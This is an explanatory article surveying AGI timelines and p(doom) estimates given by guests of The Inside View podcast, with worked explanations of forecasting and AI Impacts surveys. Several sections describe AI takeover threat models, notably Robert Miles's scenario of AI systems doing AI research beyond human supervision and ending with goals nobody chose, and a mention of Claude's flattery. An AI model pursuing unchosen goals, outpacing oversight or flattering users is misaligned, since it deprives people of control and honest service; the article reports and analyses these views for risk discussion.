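# AGI timelines and p(doom) estimates given on The Inside View podcast, 2021–2023

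## The podcast and how it asked for numbers

*The Inside View* is an interview podcast about existential risk from artificial intelligence, the possibility that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Its host is Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher from France. The show began in 2021 with Connor Leahy, co-founder of the open-source research collective EleutherAI, as its first guest. Over the next two and a half years, many guests said when they expected AI to match human abilities and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. Trazzi's podcast feed has 52 episodes, the latest from August 2024.

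The early episodes covered subjects as varied as AI-generated art, brain-computer interfaces, NFTs and a home-built machine learning computer that cost €25,000. Later ones were mostly about AI progress and safety. The audience was small. *Making 52 AI Alignment Video Explainers and Podcasts*, a funding application by Trazzi, gives a figure of 500 to 1,000 plays for most episodes, though the interview with the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach had 3,000 plays and another 35,000 video views.

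Trazzi has since moved towards campaigning. His profile on the funding site Manifund lists a documentary about SB-1047, a California AI safety bill, and a TikTok channel on AI safety. In September 2025 he went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, days after another activist began one outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco (The San Francisco Standard, 2025).

The show's name comes from forecasting. An outside view is based on how similar past cases turned out, while an inside view is based on the details of the problem itself. Trazzi takes that definition from a Google result and describes the podcast as a place for people to discuss their inside views about existential risk from AI. To predict when AI will match people, a forecaster taking an outside view might look at how long earlier technologies took to arrive. A forecaster taking an inside view would reason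 about what neural networks can learn and how they improve with size.

In AI safety, "inside view" also has a looser sense. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with people in the field, asked participants to answer from their own model of the world, "their inside view so to speak", and to avoid deferring to others. A number given this way reflects one person's reasoning, and that person might well act on a different number after accounting for informed people who disagree.

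In the show notes for Breandan Considine's episode of *The Inside View*, Trazzi explained that he sometimes invited people with different inside views so that the AI community could talk and coordinate better. Considine, a computer science PhD student at McGill University, was far more optimistic than most people in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Trazzi disagreed with many of his assumptions but published an hour and three quarters of their conversation. Bach came on because his debate with Leahy had been short and Trazzi wanted to continue it at length.

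### How the questions came up

Trazzi often asked guests for numbers directly, and he could be persistent. In *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, a 2023 transcript from The Inside View, Bach remarked that humanity is dead "per default". Trazzi tried to quantify this by asking how likely it was that half the people now alive would die within 50 years from causes other than AI. "I cannot put any numbers on this," Bach replied. Later Trazzi suggested that the way Bach lived must imply some expectation about when AGI would come. Bach answered that he had ADHD and did not really make plans.

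Trazzi also asked directly about near-term progress. He asked Irina Rish, a professor at the Université de Montréal, for the least impressive thing that AI would not do within five years, and asked Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, the same question about the next two years. An answer predicts a limit on progress that anyone can check when the period ends, but it does not give a date for AGI.

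Trazzi also collected questions from listeners on Twitter and, for Bach, on Reddit, where users had ranked them by upvotes. The most popular one for Bach was "What's your median for AGI and how do you define it?" Another asked for Bach's p(doom) and, separately, for the probability of doom from AI. Trazzi had to explain during the interview that p(doom) covered doom from any cause, including nuclear war.

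In the "change my mind" interviews, the interviewer instead started from a claim and invited people to argue with it. At Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal, the claim was "scale is all you need", meaning that larger models, more data and more computing power would be enough to reach AGI. Trazzi met Considine there when Considine sat down during the filming and stayed for two hours. At NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, the claim was that existential risk from AI is greater than 10%. Alan Chan, a PhD student at Mila who helped with several of the interviews, talked there with Christoph Schuhmann, co-founder of the open dataset organisation LAION.

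This format is good at getting people to explain their reasons, but it reveals little about their estimates, since someone who rejects "greater than 10%" may believe 9% or one in a million. The sign also gives everyone the same starting figure, and people without an estimate of their own tend to give an answer close to it.

### Timelines, medians and p(doom)

In 2022 Trazzi made a meme that placed well-known people in AI on two axes, "AGI good" and "AGI soon". "Good" meant that AGI would have good outcomes by default, and "soon" meant within five or ten years. He told Bach that the meme had taken a few hours and that most of the placements were wrong. Bach objected to being placed near Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI. The axes separate two questions that people often conflate in conversation, and a person can hold any combination of views on them.

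AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Guests set the threshold differently. Blake Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill, denied that the concept was coherent, and Rish preferred to read "AGI" as "augmented human intelligence". A short explainer episode from May 2023 presented a proposal by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that replaces the single threshold with a scale. A system is "t-AGI" if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. One-minute AGI could then arrive years before one-month AGI, and two people who disagree about when "AGI" will arrive might agree about when to expect each of these.

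A timeline is a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Guests often gave it as a median, the year by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 80% by 2100, with the remaining 20% for later or never. Another gives 2% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 98% by 2055. Both would answer "2045", but only the first sees a serious chance of AGI by 2035. Medians are popular partly because someone who thinks AGI might never come can't give an average date, but can still give a median if they think AGI will more likely than not come eventually.

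P(doom) is a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Much depends on whether the figure is a conditional estimate, one that assumes something else happens first. Suppose the first forecaster also thinks that, if AGI arrives by 2100, there is a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe. The overall probability of a catastrophe from AGI built by 2100 is then

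0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08, or 8%.

Both numbers, again invented, describe one belief, so this person could honestly give a p(doom) of 10% or 8%. A worse problem is that people with different beliefs can give the same number. Somebody who gives AGI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2100, but a 40% chance of causing catastrophe if it does, also ends up at 8% overall. This second person thinks AGI is unlikely but very dangerous, while the first thinks it is probably coming and probably manageable.

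### One person, several figures

In September 2023 Trazzi released a four-minute episode on "My views on 'doom'", a post by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. The episode features Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, but Christiano was not a guest. Christiano wrote the post because people kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome, and the answer depended on which outcome they meant.

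*Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* arranges the figures to show where they overlap. "Powerful AI" here means AI that could make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those AIs build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
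| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia |

The rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The 11% for deaths in a takeover is part of both the 22% and the 20%. Christiano thought a takeover would leave most people alive in roughly half of cases, so extinction and loss of control need separate numbers. An interviewer who asked him for "p(doom)" could have gotten 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, and a headline could have presented him as either a moderate or a pessimist.

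Even these categories leave gaps. One reader objected that a future could be neither good nor irreversibly ruined, such as one in which an immortal dictator rules for a thousand years before things improve. The estimates also depend on whether people try to prevent a takeover. The post's 15% chance of takeover by human-built systems assumes that they will. Replying to another reader, Christiano put the chance at about 50% if nobody made any effort, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario.

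Christiano also warned against reading the figures too precisely. Only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% on another, usually without having learned anything new. He suggested treating the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". If this much variation is typical, and Christiano had thought about the question more than most, a ten-point gap between two guests means very little, and a similar gap between two statements by the same guest does not show a change of mind.

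### When the guest was speaking

Some episodes of *The Inside View* came out months after they were recorded, so release dates can mislead readers about what a guest knew at the time. Siméon Campos, founder of the organisation SaferAI, recorded his interview in October 2022, but Trazzi's episode list gives its release date as 29 April 2023. In those six months, OpenAI released ChatGPT and then GPT-4, and many people in the field shortened their timelines. According to the show notes, the conversation reflects what people knew in October. The episode's title has no date, however, so a reader who sorts the list by release date could wrongly assume that Campos was speaking after GPT-4 came out.

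The interview with Aran Komatsuzaki, a lead researcher at EleutherAI, took longer to come out. Trazzi recorded it in June 2022, put off editing it, and eventually decided it was too old to publish. In July 2023 he challenged himself to release a video every day, and he published the interview on 19 July with "[JUNE 2022]" at the front of the title. By then, InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that Komatsuzaki was enthusiastic about in the interview, had turned out to be an ancestor of ChatGPT.

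The delay also changes the date implied by any forecast given as a number of years away. "Five years away" means October 2027 if counted from October 2022, but April 2028 if counted from the release of Campos's episode. The notes for most episodes give no recording date, so the release date is only the latest possible date for the guest's remarks. Paying supporters, for instance, could access Bach's interview about three weeks before its public release.

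### Who answered, and what they were answering

Trazzi chose many of his guests through personal connections. The economist Phil Trammell was a former roommate. Nina Rimsky, a software engineer working on AI deception, had met Trazzi at a party two days before her episode. Trazzi invited Komatsuzaki because an earlier guest, Ethan Caballero, had named him as an influence. Caballero, Richards, Rish and Chan all belonged to Mila, and Leahy, Komatsuzaki and Curtis Huebner all belonged to EleutherAI. Their estimates are therefore not independent, because people who share a chat server or a workplace pick up each other's arguments and sometimes each other's predicted dates. The share of guests who held a given view reflects who Trazzi knew and what he was curious about, and is not a guide to opinion among AI researchers in general.

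The questions varied from guest to guest. According to the chapter titles, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind discussed the probability of dying before 2100 from unaligned AI, Rish the probability of existential risk from AGI, and Huebner the probability of doom. A permanent dictatorship in which everyone survived would count under Rish's heading but not Krakovna's, and only Krakovna's has a deadline. Such differences can change answers substantially. In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace recalls that surveyed researchers gave much later dates for AI doing every occupation than for "high-level machine intelligence", a quite similar milestone.

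Guests were speaking aloud, often without preparation. Trazzi called the conversation between Chan and the researcher Max Kaufmann "completely impromptu", and one of its chapters is titled "AGI Timelines Are Uncertain And Anchored By Vibes". Transcription also adds errors. The Inside View's transcript of the Bach interview puts the listener's question about p(doom) under Bach's name, although Trazzi clearly read it out. A few lines later Bach says that the probability of doom in the physical universe is one, on a long enough timescale, and the words "Let's say in like a hundred years" follow in the same paragraph. Those words were much more likely Trazzi cutting in to ask for a deadline, but as printed they make Bach appear certain of doom within a century.

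## Guests who thought catastrophe likely and AGI near

Connor Leahy, Robert Miles, Siméon Campos and Curtis Huebner all thought AGI could come soon and worried that it would go badly. Alex Lawsen, an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discussed forecasting on the show in 2022 and disagreed with Leahy about how people should respond to news of AI progress.

| Guest | Recorded | Released | Timeline | P(doom) | Latest later view |
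|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor Leahy | not stated | 2021 and 2022 | 2022: even a 30% chance of AGI within five years is enough to act on | no number found; "I expect to die" | 2025: wants an international ban on superintelligence; no number |
| Alex Lawsen | not stated | 2022 | differs from the Metaculus forecast; no year found | none found | none found |
| Robert Miles | mid-2022 | 2022 | about ten years | no number found | 2025: 10–90%; AGI probably less than seven years away |
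| Siméon Campos | October 2022 | 29 April 2023 | short; no year found | none found | undated: safe AGI could prevent a catastrophe |
| Curtis Huebner | not stated | July 2023 | median around 2028, previously 2027 | 90% | none found |

### Connor Leahy

By the time Leahy returned to the show in 2022, he had co-founded Conjecture, a company that aimed to make AGI safe through alignment research. He said that other organisations entertained the possibility of AGI within five years, but only Conjecture had fully committed to acting on it. He thought this was justified "even if we just have 30% on it happening," because AGI in five years would require a lot of work that people planning for fifteen years were not doing.

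That 30% is not Leahy's forecast, because his own probability could have been higher and the remark doesn't cover anything after the fifth year. His forecast is in the episode's separate chapter on AGI timelines, which is about 21 minutes long. The five-year window runs until 2027, so it is still open in December 2026.

Leahy thought people were too calm about AI. He suggested imagining the present as a horror film and asking when the audience would wonder why the characters weren't screaming. He thought OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, and its image generator, DALL-E, were well past that point. One reader replied that a 1970s audience would have screamed at SHRDLU, an early program that could converse about toy blocks, and SHRDLU turned out to be a dead end. This is a good objection because the horror-film test measures only how startling a system looks, and a forecaster also needs to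 know whether the method behind it will keep improving. There were better grounds for expecting that of GPT-3, but they are separate from the horror-film test.

He was pessimistic because he expected short timelines and thought alignment was hard. He believed researchers would solve it given a hundred years, but he mostly agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky that they would not solve it in five with almost nobody working on it. He thought testing was of limited help, since by the time a test of a dangerous system went wrong it would be too late. He also worried that alignment research could accidentally shorten timelines. Someone trying to make a model easier to understand might find a change that made it five times more efficient, so Conjecture kept its work private by default.

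"I expect to die," Leahy said in the same interview. "I expect this not to work out." He was discussing "Death with Dignity", a 2022 post in which Yudkowsky treated humanity's failure as nearly certain and urged people to improve the odds anyway. Leahy compared this to reward shaping, which gives a learning system partial credit for steps towards a goal. He found it healthier to work this way, counting progress towards survival as worthwhile even if humanity fell short. He attached no probability or date to the remark, so any p(doom) figure based on it would be a guess.

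Leahy kept making the case elsewhere. In a January 2023 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets*, he argued against treating market prices as conclusive. An assistant who learns that the CEO of a big company has died can profit from the news, because prices reflect it only after somebody trades on it. By the same reasoning, calm markets are weak evidence against short timelines if few investors have thought about AGI. In June 2023, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?*, he discussed why existential risks from AI might arrive soon.

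In *The AI Doomers*, a November 2025 episode of the podcast The Last Invention, Connor Leahy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Nate Soares argued for a global halt to the AI race and an international ban on superintelligence. According to Wikipedia, Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence.

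He gave no new estimate with any of this. His position changed most clearly on what should be done. In 2022 he was running a company to solve the technical problem, and he was encouraged that OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, answered his messages. By 2025 he wanted the race stopped altogether. The two positions are consistent, since a ban would provide some of the time he thought alignment needed.

### Should people "update all the way"?

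Leahy also argued that anyone who expects the next big result to shorten their timeline again should "update all the way" now and adopt the timeline they expect to end up with.

The principle behind this is sound. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is:

P(today) = P(news) × P(after news) + P(no news) × P(after no news)

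If the right-hand side is larger, today's probability is too low. But the equation also has a term for no news, which Lawsen addressed in his reply. In *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*, he described situations in which all the positive evidence points the same way and the only negative evidence is that nothing happens. A good forecaster would then make a tiny update in one direction every uneventful day and a large one in the other direction every few weeks or months, and people remember only the large ones.

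Forecasters who update on striking AI results but not on quiet weeks can greatly overestimate the chance of fast progress. As a hypothetical example, suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be on a fast path, with a striking result in one week out of four, or a slow path, with one in eight. A striking result should raise the probability of the fast path from 50% to 67%, and a quiet week should lower it from 50% to 46%. After four striking results and 18 quiet weeks, the forecaster should be back at about 50%, but would be at 94% if they had ignored the quiet weeks.

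Lawsen added that the more confidently the fast path predicts striking results, the more a quiet week counts against it. If the fast path meant a striking result in three weeks out of four, a single quiet week should lower a forecaster's probability of that path from 50% to 22%. He said he wasn't sure he was describing Leahy's position fairly. Even so, his point limits the advice. Someone whose timelines keep shrinking should first check whether they have been counting the quiet weeks, because the trend may come from leaving them out.

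The two were arguing about real changes in public forecasts. In 2022 the expected date of AGI on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' predictions, moved closer twice, following impressive language models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM. The excitement may have drawn in new forecasters with shorter timelines. A friend of Lawsen's tested this by looking only at people who had already made a prediction on the question, and their median had moved closer too, so newcomers can't account for the whole change. The existing forecasters could still have been making the mistake that Lawsen described.

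Lawsen disputed one argument for scepticism about AGI, that forecasters should expect things to carry on roughly as they are and so need very strong evidence for dramatic claims about AI. He said that if various historical curves carry on smoothly, they lead to "really weird behavior pretty quickly". But he thought economic growth curves justified only careful attention to the next few decades, and that a confident prediction would also need a detailed account of how AI was developing.

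His own timeline is less clear. One chapter of the episode is titled "How Alex's AI Timelines Differ From Metaculus", but the title gives neither a year nor the direction of the difference. With neither a starting figure nor a later one, there is no way to tell whether his estimate has changed.

### Curtis Huebner

Huebner, EleutherAI's head of alignment, gave the most pessimistic number of the group. The chapter titles of his July 2023 episode list a 90% probability of doom and a median for AGI of "around 2028", a year later than his previous median. Trazzi said in his introduction that Huebner expected AGI in four to five years, which would be 2027 or 2028.

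It is unclear from the chapter title whether the 90% assumes that AGI arrives. If it is an overall probability, and Huebner also gave AGI a 95% chance of ever arriving, he would have to think catastrophe about 95% likely given AGI, because 0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.90. Katja Grace gave a much lower estimate, a 7% chance of AI destroying the world. Moving from 7% to 90% would take evidence about 120 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

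Before giving his median, Huebner spent about 14 minutes on how much compute a dangerous model would need and how large it would be. He then went through the details of his model and discussed why the estimate might be wrong. The episode's outline gives neither figure, so readers can't follow his calculation from it.

Part of the discussion concerned a well-known report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cotra estimates how much computation a human brain performs, uses that to estimate how much it would take to train a machine with comparable abilities, and forecasts AGI for when somebody could afford that much.

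The amount of computing power a dangerous model would need is very uncertain, but while computing power grows quickly, a forecaster can be badly wrong about it and still have a short timeline. If the computing power behind the largest models grows fourfold each year, a dangerous model that needs ten times more than the forecaster thinks would arrive about 20 months later than forecast, and one that needs a thousand times more would arrive five years later. An accidental breakthrough of the kind Leahy worries about would bring the date forward by about 14 months if it raised efficiency fivefold. Slower growth would make all of these shifts longer.

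Huebner spoke when companies were placing huge orders for the H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. One chapter title refers to 400,000 of them "rolling down the assembly line" and to AIs soon working on their own source code. He and Trazzi discussed whether fully automating AI research with more computing power could cause a fast takeoff, a sudden, steep rise in AI abilities. They also discussed race dynamics, since the companies ordering chips knew that others were too.

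The conversation has a two-minute chapter on the best counterarguments to Huebner's 90% estimate, but the chapter title doesn't identify them. The chapter on why his compute estimate might be wrong lasts seven and a half minutes. An error in the compute estimate would mainly change when he expects AGI. A later date wouldn't by itself be a reason to think AGI would be safe, although the extra time might help.

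Under his online name, AI_WAIFU, Huebner had answered Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" with a defiant comment that began "Fuck that noise". Leahy, who knew him from EleutherAI, suggested that people like Huebner see no value in futures where humanity loses, whereas Leahy himself and Yudkowsky gave partial credit for coming close. They disagreed about how to work under bad odds, and Huebner rejected the mood of Yudkowsky's post even though he gave humanity only a 10% chance.

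No later estimate from Huebner has turned up. His median year, 2028, is still more than a year away as of December 2026. Because it is only a median, he wouldn't necessarily be wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2028.

### Siméon Campos

The title of Campos's episode, recorded before ChatGPT came out, attributes "Short Timelines" to him. Its chapters cover putting numbers on confidence, the probability of longer timelines and "Betting On Arrival Of AGI". None of the titles includes a year, a percentage or the terms of a bet, such as its deadline, stakes or test for whether AGI has arrived, so readers can't tell from them whether any bet is still open or who is winning.

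According to the outline, Campos thought GPT-3 was already decent at reasoning. He saw technical talent as the bottleneck in AI research and expected AI systems that write code to create feedback loops in that research. Together, these views make a case for faster progress, because coding systems would add to the scarce supply of technical talent. He thought a bear market could delay AGI somewhat. He also argued that AGI would not need much intelligence to do damage, so it could be dangerous before it looked superhuman.

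Campos therefore wanted 10,000 people working on alignment, and he considered it relatively feasible for governments to control access to computing power. The United States had just provided an example by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He also thought that short timelines made AI regulation easier, an unusual position given how slowly governments tend to legislate.

Campos was more hopeful in *Siméon Campos*, an undated Foresight Institute podcast interview. He said that safe AGI could both prevent a catastrophe and offer a path to a "eucatastrophe", a sudden turn for the better. This does not imply a lower p(doom), since he could believe it and still think safe AGI unlikely.

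### Robert Miles

Miles came on the show in mid-2022. In the episode description, Trazzi called him "not that optimistic about humanity's survival" but gave no percentage. The figure for Miles's timeline comes from a 2025 conversation with Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*, in the episode *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*. Shapira reminded Miles that he had once thought AGI was about ten years away, and asked whether it was now seven. Miles said that seven seemed plausible but on the high end, and that less than seven was more likely than more.

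Ten years from 2022 and seven years from 2025 both end in 2032. Miles's estimate moved from about 2032 to somewhat earlier, and he said he had come down "but not enormously".

That is a small change for three years that included ChatGPT and GPT-4. Miles said he didn't feel he had learned much about AI since 2022. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already shown that language models improve a great deal as they get bigger, and the trend continued as he had expected. If anything, he had expected slightly more progress from better algorithms. He had in effect followed Leahy's advice by counting on scaling in advance, so its continued success gave him little reason to change his forecast.

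Miles told Shapira that a p(doom) below 10% or above 90% was overconfident, and that any number in between was defensible. By that standard, Grace was too confident and Huebner was at the limit. Shapira suggested that Miles was really above 50%. Miles said "yeah", but immediately went back to stressing how uncertain he was.

Most of that uncertainty was about how people would respond. Miles was fairly confident that humanity would be fine if it made all the right choices, and equally confident of disaster if it ignored the problem. If, for illustration, the chance of catastrophe is 5% in the first case and 95% in the second, someone who gives humanity an 80% chance of responding well has a p(doom) of 23%, and someone who gives it a 20% chance has a p(doom) of 77%, even if they agree about the technology. Miles said his technical views were fairly stable, but his view of politics changed with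 his blood sugar, his sleep and how much time he had been spending on X.

Miles also doubted that the exact number deserved so much attention. He asked Shapira to imagine engineers arguing over whether a skyscraper had an 80% chance of collapsing and killing everyone inside or only a 2 or 3% chance, when either figure would be a reason to stop. For a project that could kill large numbers of people, he wanted a coherent technical argument that it would not fail catastrophically, so that the only remaining risk was a mistake in the argument. He knew of no such argument for advanced AI. The lack of one is a strong reason for caution at Grace's 7% as well as at Huebner's 90%.

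Miles described to Shapira a catastrophe that begins with AI systems doing AI research. People supervise them at first, but too much is happening for anyone to follow. The systems then discover something that works better than today's language models, and progress speeds up. Most of what researchers have learned about controlling language models no longer applies, because the new systems work differently. After several such generations, very capable systems have goals that nobody chose. Miles's best guess was a strange mixture related to scoring well on benchmarks and pleasing human evaluators. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether this story was more likely than others or just more coherent.

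One step in the argument applies even if today's systems behave well. An AI that builds a successor faces its own alignment problem and can fail to solve it, just as people can. Miles liked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, although its flattery made him nervous. But good behaviour in one generation of AI didn't guarantee good behaviour in the next.

The title of another interview quotes Miles as saying *There is a good chance this kills everyone*, but he told Shapira that he disliked the word "doomed" because it suggests a danger that nobody can escape, and he considered this one "very escapable". There is no percentage from 2022, so it is unclear whether his p(doom) has risen or fallen. His work had changed. He still found the technical questions more interesting, but he was planning more videos answering bad arguments about AI risk because he had come to think that the outcome depended more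 on what people did.

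## Guests who put the risk lower or left it open

Katja Grace and Joscha Bach both thought AI was more likely to spare humanity than to destroy it. Victoria Krakovna and Jesse Hoogland discussed the odds on the show, but the chapter titles don't include their figures. Both have since given high estimates of the risk.

| Guest | Recorded | Released | Timeline | P(doom) | Latest later view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
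| Katja Grace | not stated | 2022 | none found | about 7% that "AI destroys the world" | 2024: still discussing how to reduce the risk; no new number found |
| Victoria Krakovna | not stated | 12 January 2023 | none found | chapter title only; no number found | undated: about 10% chance of extinction within 15 years |
| Jesse Hoogland | not stated | 2023 | none found | chapter title only; no number found | 2026: 10–90%; median of five years until AI does all AI research |
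| Joscha Bach | 2023 | 2023 | "any day now" or 80 years, leaning towards the next few | no number for AI; AGI wiping out humanity "not super likely" | none found |

### Katja Grace

Grace told Trazzi in 2022 that her probability for "AI destroys the world" was "probably something like 7%". She gave no deadline. She was optimistic mainly because she thought the AI safety community was probably mistaken about how bad the situation is. She expected the world to survive AGI for the same "mundane reasons" that it survives other things.

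This argument is close to an outside view. People have feared many inventions, and the world has survived all of them. That record is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody would be around to record a counterexample. Grace also noted that giving a figure as low as 7% means she must think some of the people around her are quite wrong.

Grace did have a clear picture of how things could go badly. Until now, each person has had one brain's worth of thinking to use, which has kept mental work fairly equally distributed. Advanced AI would release a "fire hose" of new cognitive labour, and much of it could go to one company or one narrow set of goals. People would also be creating new agents, something like alien minds. She thought the giant risk was the combination of the two, in which huge amounts of cognitive labour go to minds whose goals are not ours.

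A 7% chance of losing the world is easily enough to justify caution, and Grace wanted people to consider slowing AI down. She was preparing a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had set out reasons against it. One was that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and let somebody else win the race. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace wrote that her part of the AI safety community had shown little interest in the idea, and called this a misjudgement.

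Grace answered the arms-race objection by saying that AI may not be an arms race at all. In a classic arms race, each side gains by building more weapons whatever the other side does, but that isn't true if the weapon kills the side that wins. She thought racing could still make sense in some versions of the problem, but often would not.

Whether a government should hold back depends on how bad it would be to lose the race. Suppose it values winning at 100, a rival's safe victory at 60 and extinction at 0. If it holds back, the rival builds AGI carefully, with a 2% chance of killing everyone, so holding back is worth 0.98 × 60, or about 59. If it races, it wins but takes a larger risk, *q*, of killing everyone, so racing is worth 100 × (1 − *q*). Racing is therefore the better choice until *q* reaches about 41%. If *q* is 7%, Grace's estimate, the government would hold back only if it valued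 a rival's safe victory at about 95 or more. Her argument should therefore appeal most to people who care far more about whether AGI goes well than about who builds it. A government that dreads losing would hold back only if it thought the risk was much higher.

The Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers* (2024) covers arms races, slowing down and ways to reduce the risk. In August 2024 Grace and Nathan Young published a post on ten arguments that AI is an existential risk. No newer probability of her own has turned up, so it is unclear whether she would still say 7%.

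#### The blogging bet

Grace also bet Trazzi $1,000 to his $100 that AI would not make blogging far more efficient within two years. She would expect to profit at those odds only if she thought her chance of losing was below about 9% (100 in 1,100). OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

The exact terms are missing. Grace wrote afterwards that she had forgotten them, wasn't going to listen to herself talk for long enough to find out, and would be curious to hear from anyone who did. No record of a settlement has turned up either. The wording matters because by 2024 a chatbot could draft a post in seconds, but it might have saved very little time for a blogger who writes to work out what they think.

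### The AI Impacts surveys

The episode's other main subject was a survey of machine learning researchers that Grace had just run at AI Impacts. Her team wrote to half of the researchers who had published at two large conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. She recalled a response rate of about 15%; the published figure is 17%, or 738 people.

The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It excluded tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. One group of researchers gave the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. Another group estimated the probability that HLMI would exist by given years. A third answered about full automation of labour, when AI can do every occupation.

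The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2060, and of full automation of labour about a century later. It is hard to see how machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, yet need another hundred years before they could do every occupation. Most likely, many respondents had no settled forecast and the wording of the question influenced their answers.

On risk, the survey asked researchers to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes, with no deadline. The median answer for "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, was 5%. Of the respondents, 48% gave it at least 10%, and a quarter gave it zero. Grace's 7% is close to the median, and Huebner's 90% is far outside the usual range.

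Researchers had also become more concerned about alignment since AI Impacts' previous survey, in 2016. The share who gave the problem the top rating rose from 5% to 20% for importance and from 1% to 8% for the value of working on it now. The share who thought it much harder than other problems in the field rose from 9% to 26%.

In January 2024, AI Impacts published the results of a larger 2023 survey, which 2,778 AI authors answered. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, still almost 70 years after HLMI. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Expected dates had moved much more than views of the danger. AI Impacts reanalysed the 2023 data in December 2024, and Grace published answers to questions about the survey's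 methods in October 2025.

About five in six people didn't reply in each survey, which could bias the results in either direction. For example, researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to respond, while those who find the subject silly may delete the email. Building AI systems is also a different skill from forecasting their effects. The surveys show that serious concern about extinction is common among people who publish AI research, but they are a poor guide to how large the risk is.

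### Victoria Krakovna

Krakovna is an alignment researcher at DeepMind and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Her episode, *Victoria Krakovna*, came out on 12 January 2023. Trazzi's outline lists almost five minutes on her optimism about alignment and the chance of dying before 2100 from unaligned AI, but doesn't include her answer.

Much of the conversation was about "AGI ruin", a list of arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky for expecting AGI to kill everyone. DeepMind's alignment team had written up its opinions on these arguments. According to *Victoria Krakovna on AGI Ruin, the Sharp Left Turn*, the team objected most to the idea of a "pivotal act". Yudkowsky argues that once one group can build AGI, others will be able to within months or a couple of years, and one of them will build a version that destroys the world. He concludes that somebody has to use the first AGI to stop everyone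 else, because nothing people could do without it would be enough.

Krakovna thought that deploying a powerful AGI to stop everyone else from deploying one was itself very dangerous. The argument for doing so also assumes that nothing else could work, which depends on pessimism about whether people can coordinate. She was more hopeful about cooperation, at least between Western AI companies. Global cooperation would be harder, but she wasn't sure it was necessary.

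She was much closer to Yudkowsky on the technology. She largely agreed that it is hard to remove an AI's ability to find harmful creative solutions without also removing its ability to find useful ones. Her example was Move 37, an unexpected move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Go champion Lee Sedol. An AI that could cure cancer would need the same kind of originality, and could apply it to goals people never wanted. She doubted that the internet contains many workable plans for disempowering humanity, so an AI would have to go beyond its training data to find one, as AlphaGo had gone beyond human play.

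Krakovna therefore disagrees with the pessimists mostly about what people will do, as Robert Miles did. Her estimate still isn't low. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, she put the chance that AI causes extinction over the next 15 years at around 10%. The interview is undated, but it is probably later than the podcast because it describes her as a scientist at Google DeepMind, a name that dates from April 2023.

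Krakovna's 10% is high because it covers only 15 years, whereas Grace's 7% covers all of time. If the risk continued at the same rate, it would reach about 42% over 77 years, roughly the span from Krakovna's episode to 2100. She may well think the danger is concentrated in the years when AGI first arrives, so the 42% only shows how much the deadline matters and is not her answer to Trazzi's question.

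She worries most about AI that seeks power in pursuit of goals nobody intended. She said her view of the risk rests about 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on examples from real systems. A reader who distrusts conceptual arguments could accept all of her experimental evidence and still put the risk well below 10%.

### Jesse Hoogland

When Hoogland appeared on the show in 2023, he was a research assistant in David Krueger's AI safety lab at Cambridge. His episode has a chapter of under two and a half minutes called "Jesse's Story And Probability Of Doom". The title again gives no number, so there is no baseline for comparison with his later view.

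He has since co-founded Timaeus, a research organisation that studies how structure forms inside neural networks. In 2026 he spoke to the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast *Manifold* and put his p(doom) at "10 to 90%". He defined doom to include extinction, a future in which perhaps only the Amish survive, and one in which humanity stays on Earth, never fulfils its potential and eventually dies out.

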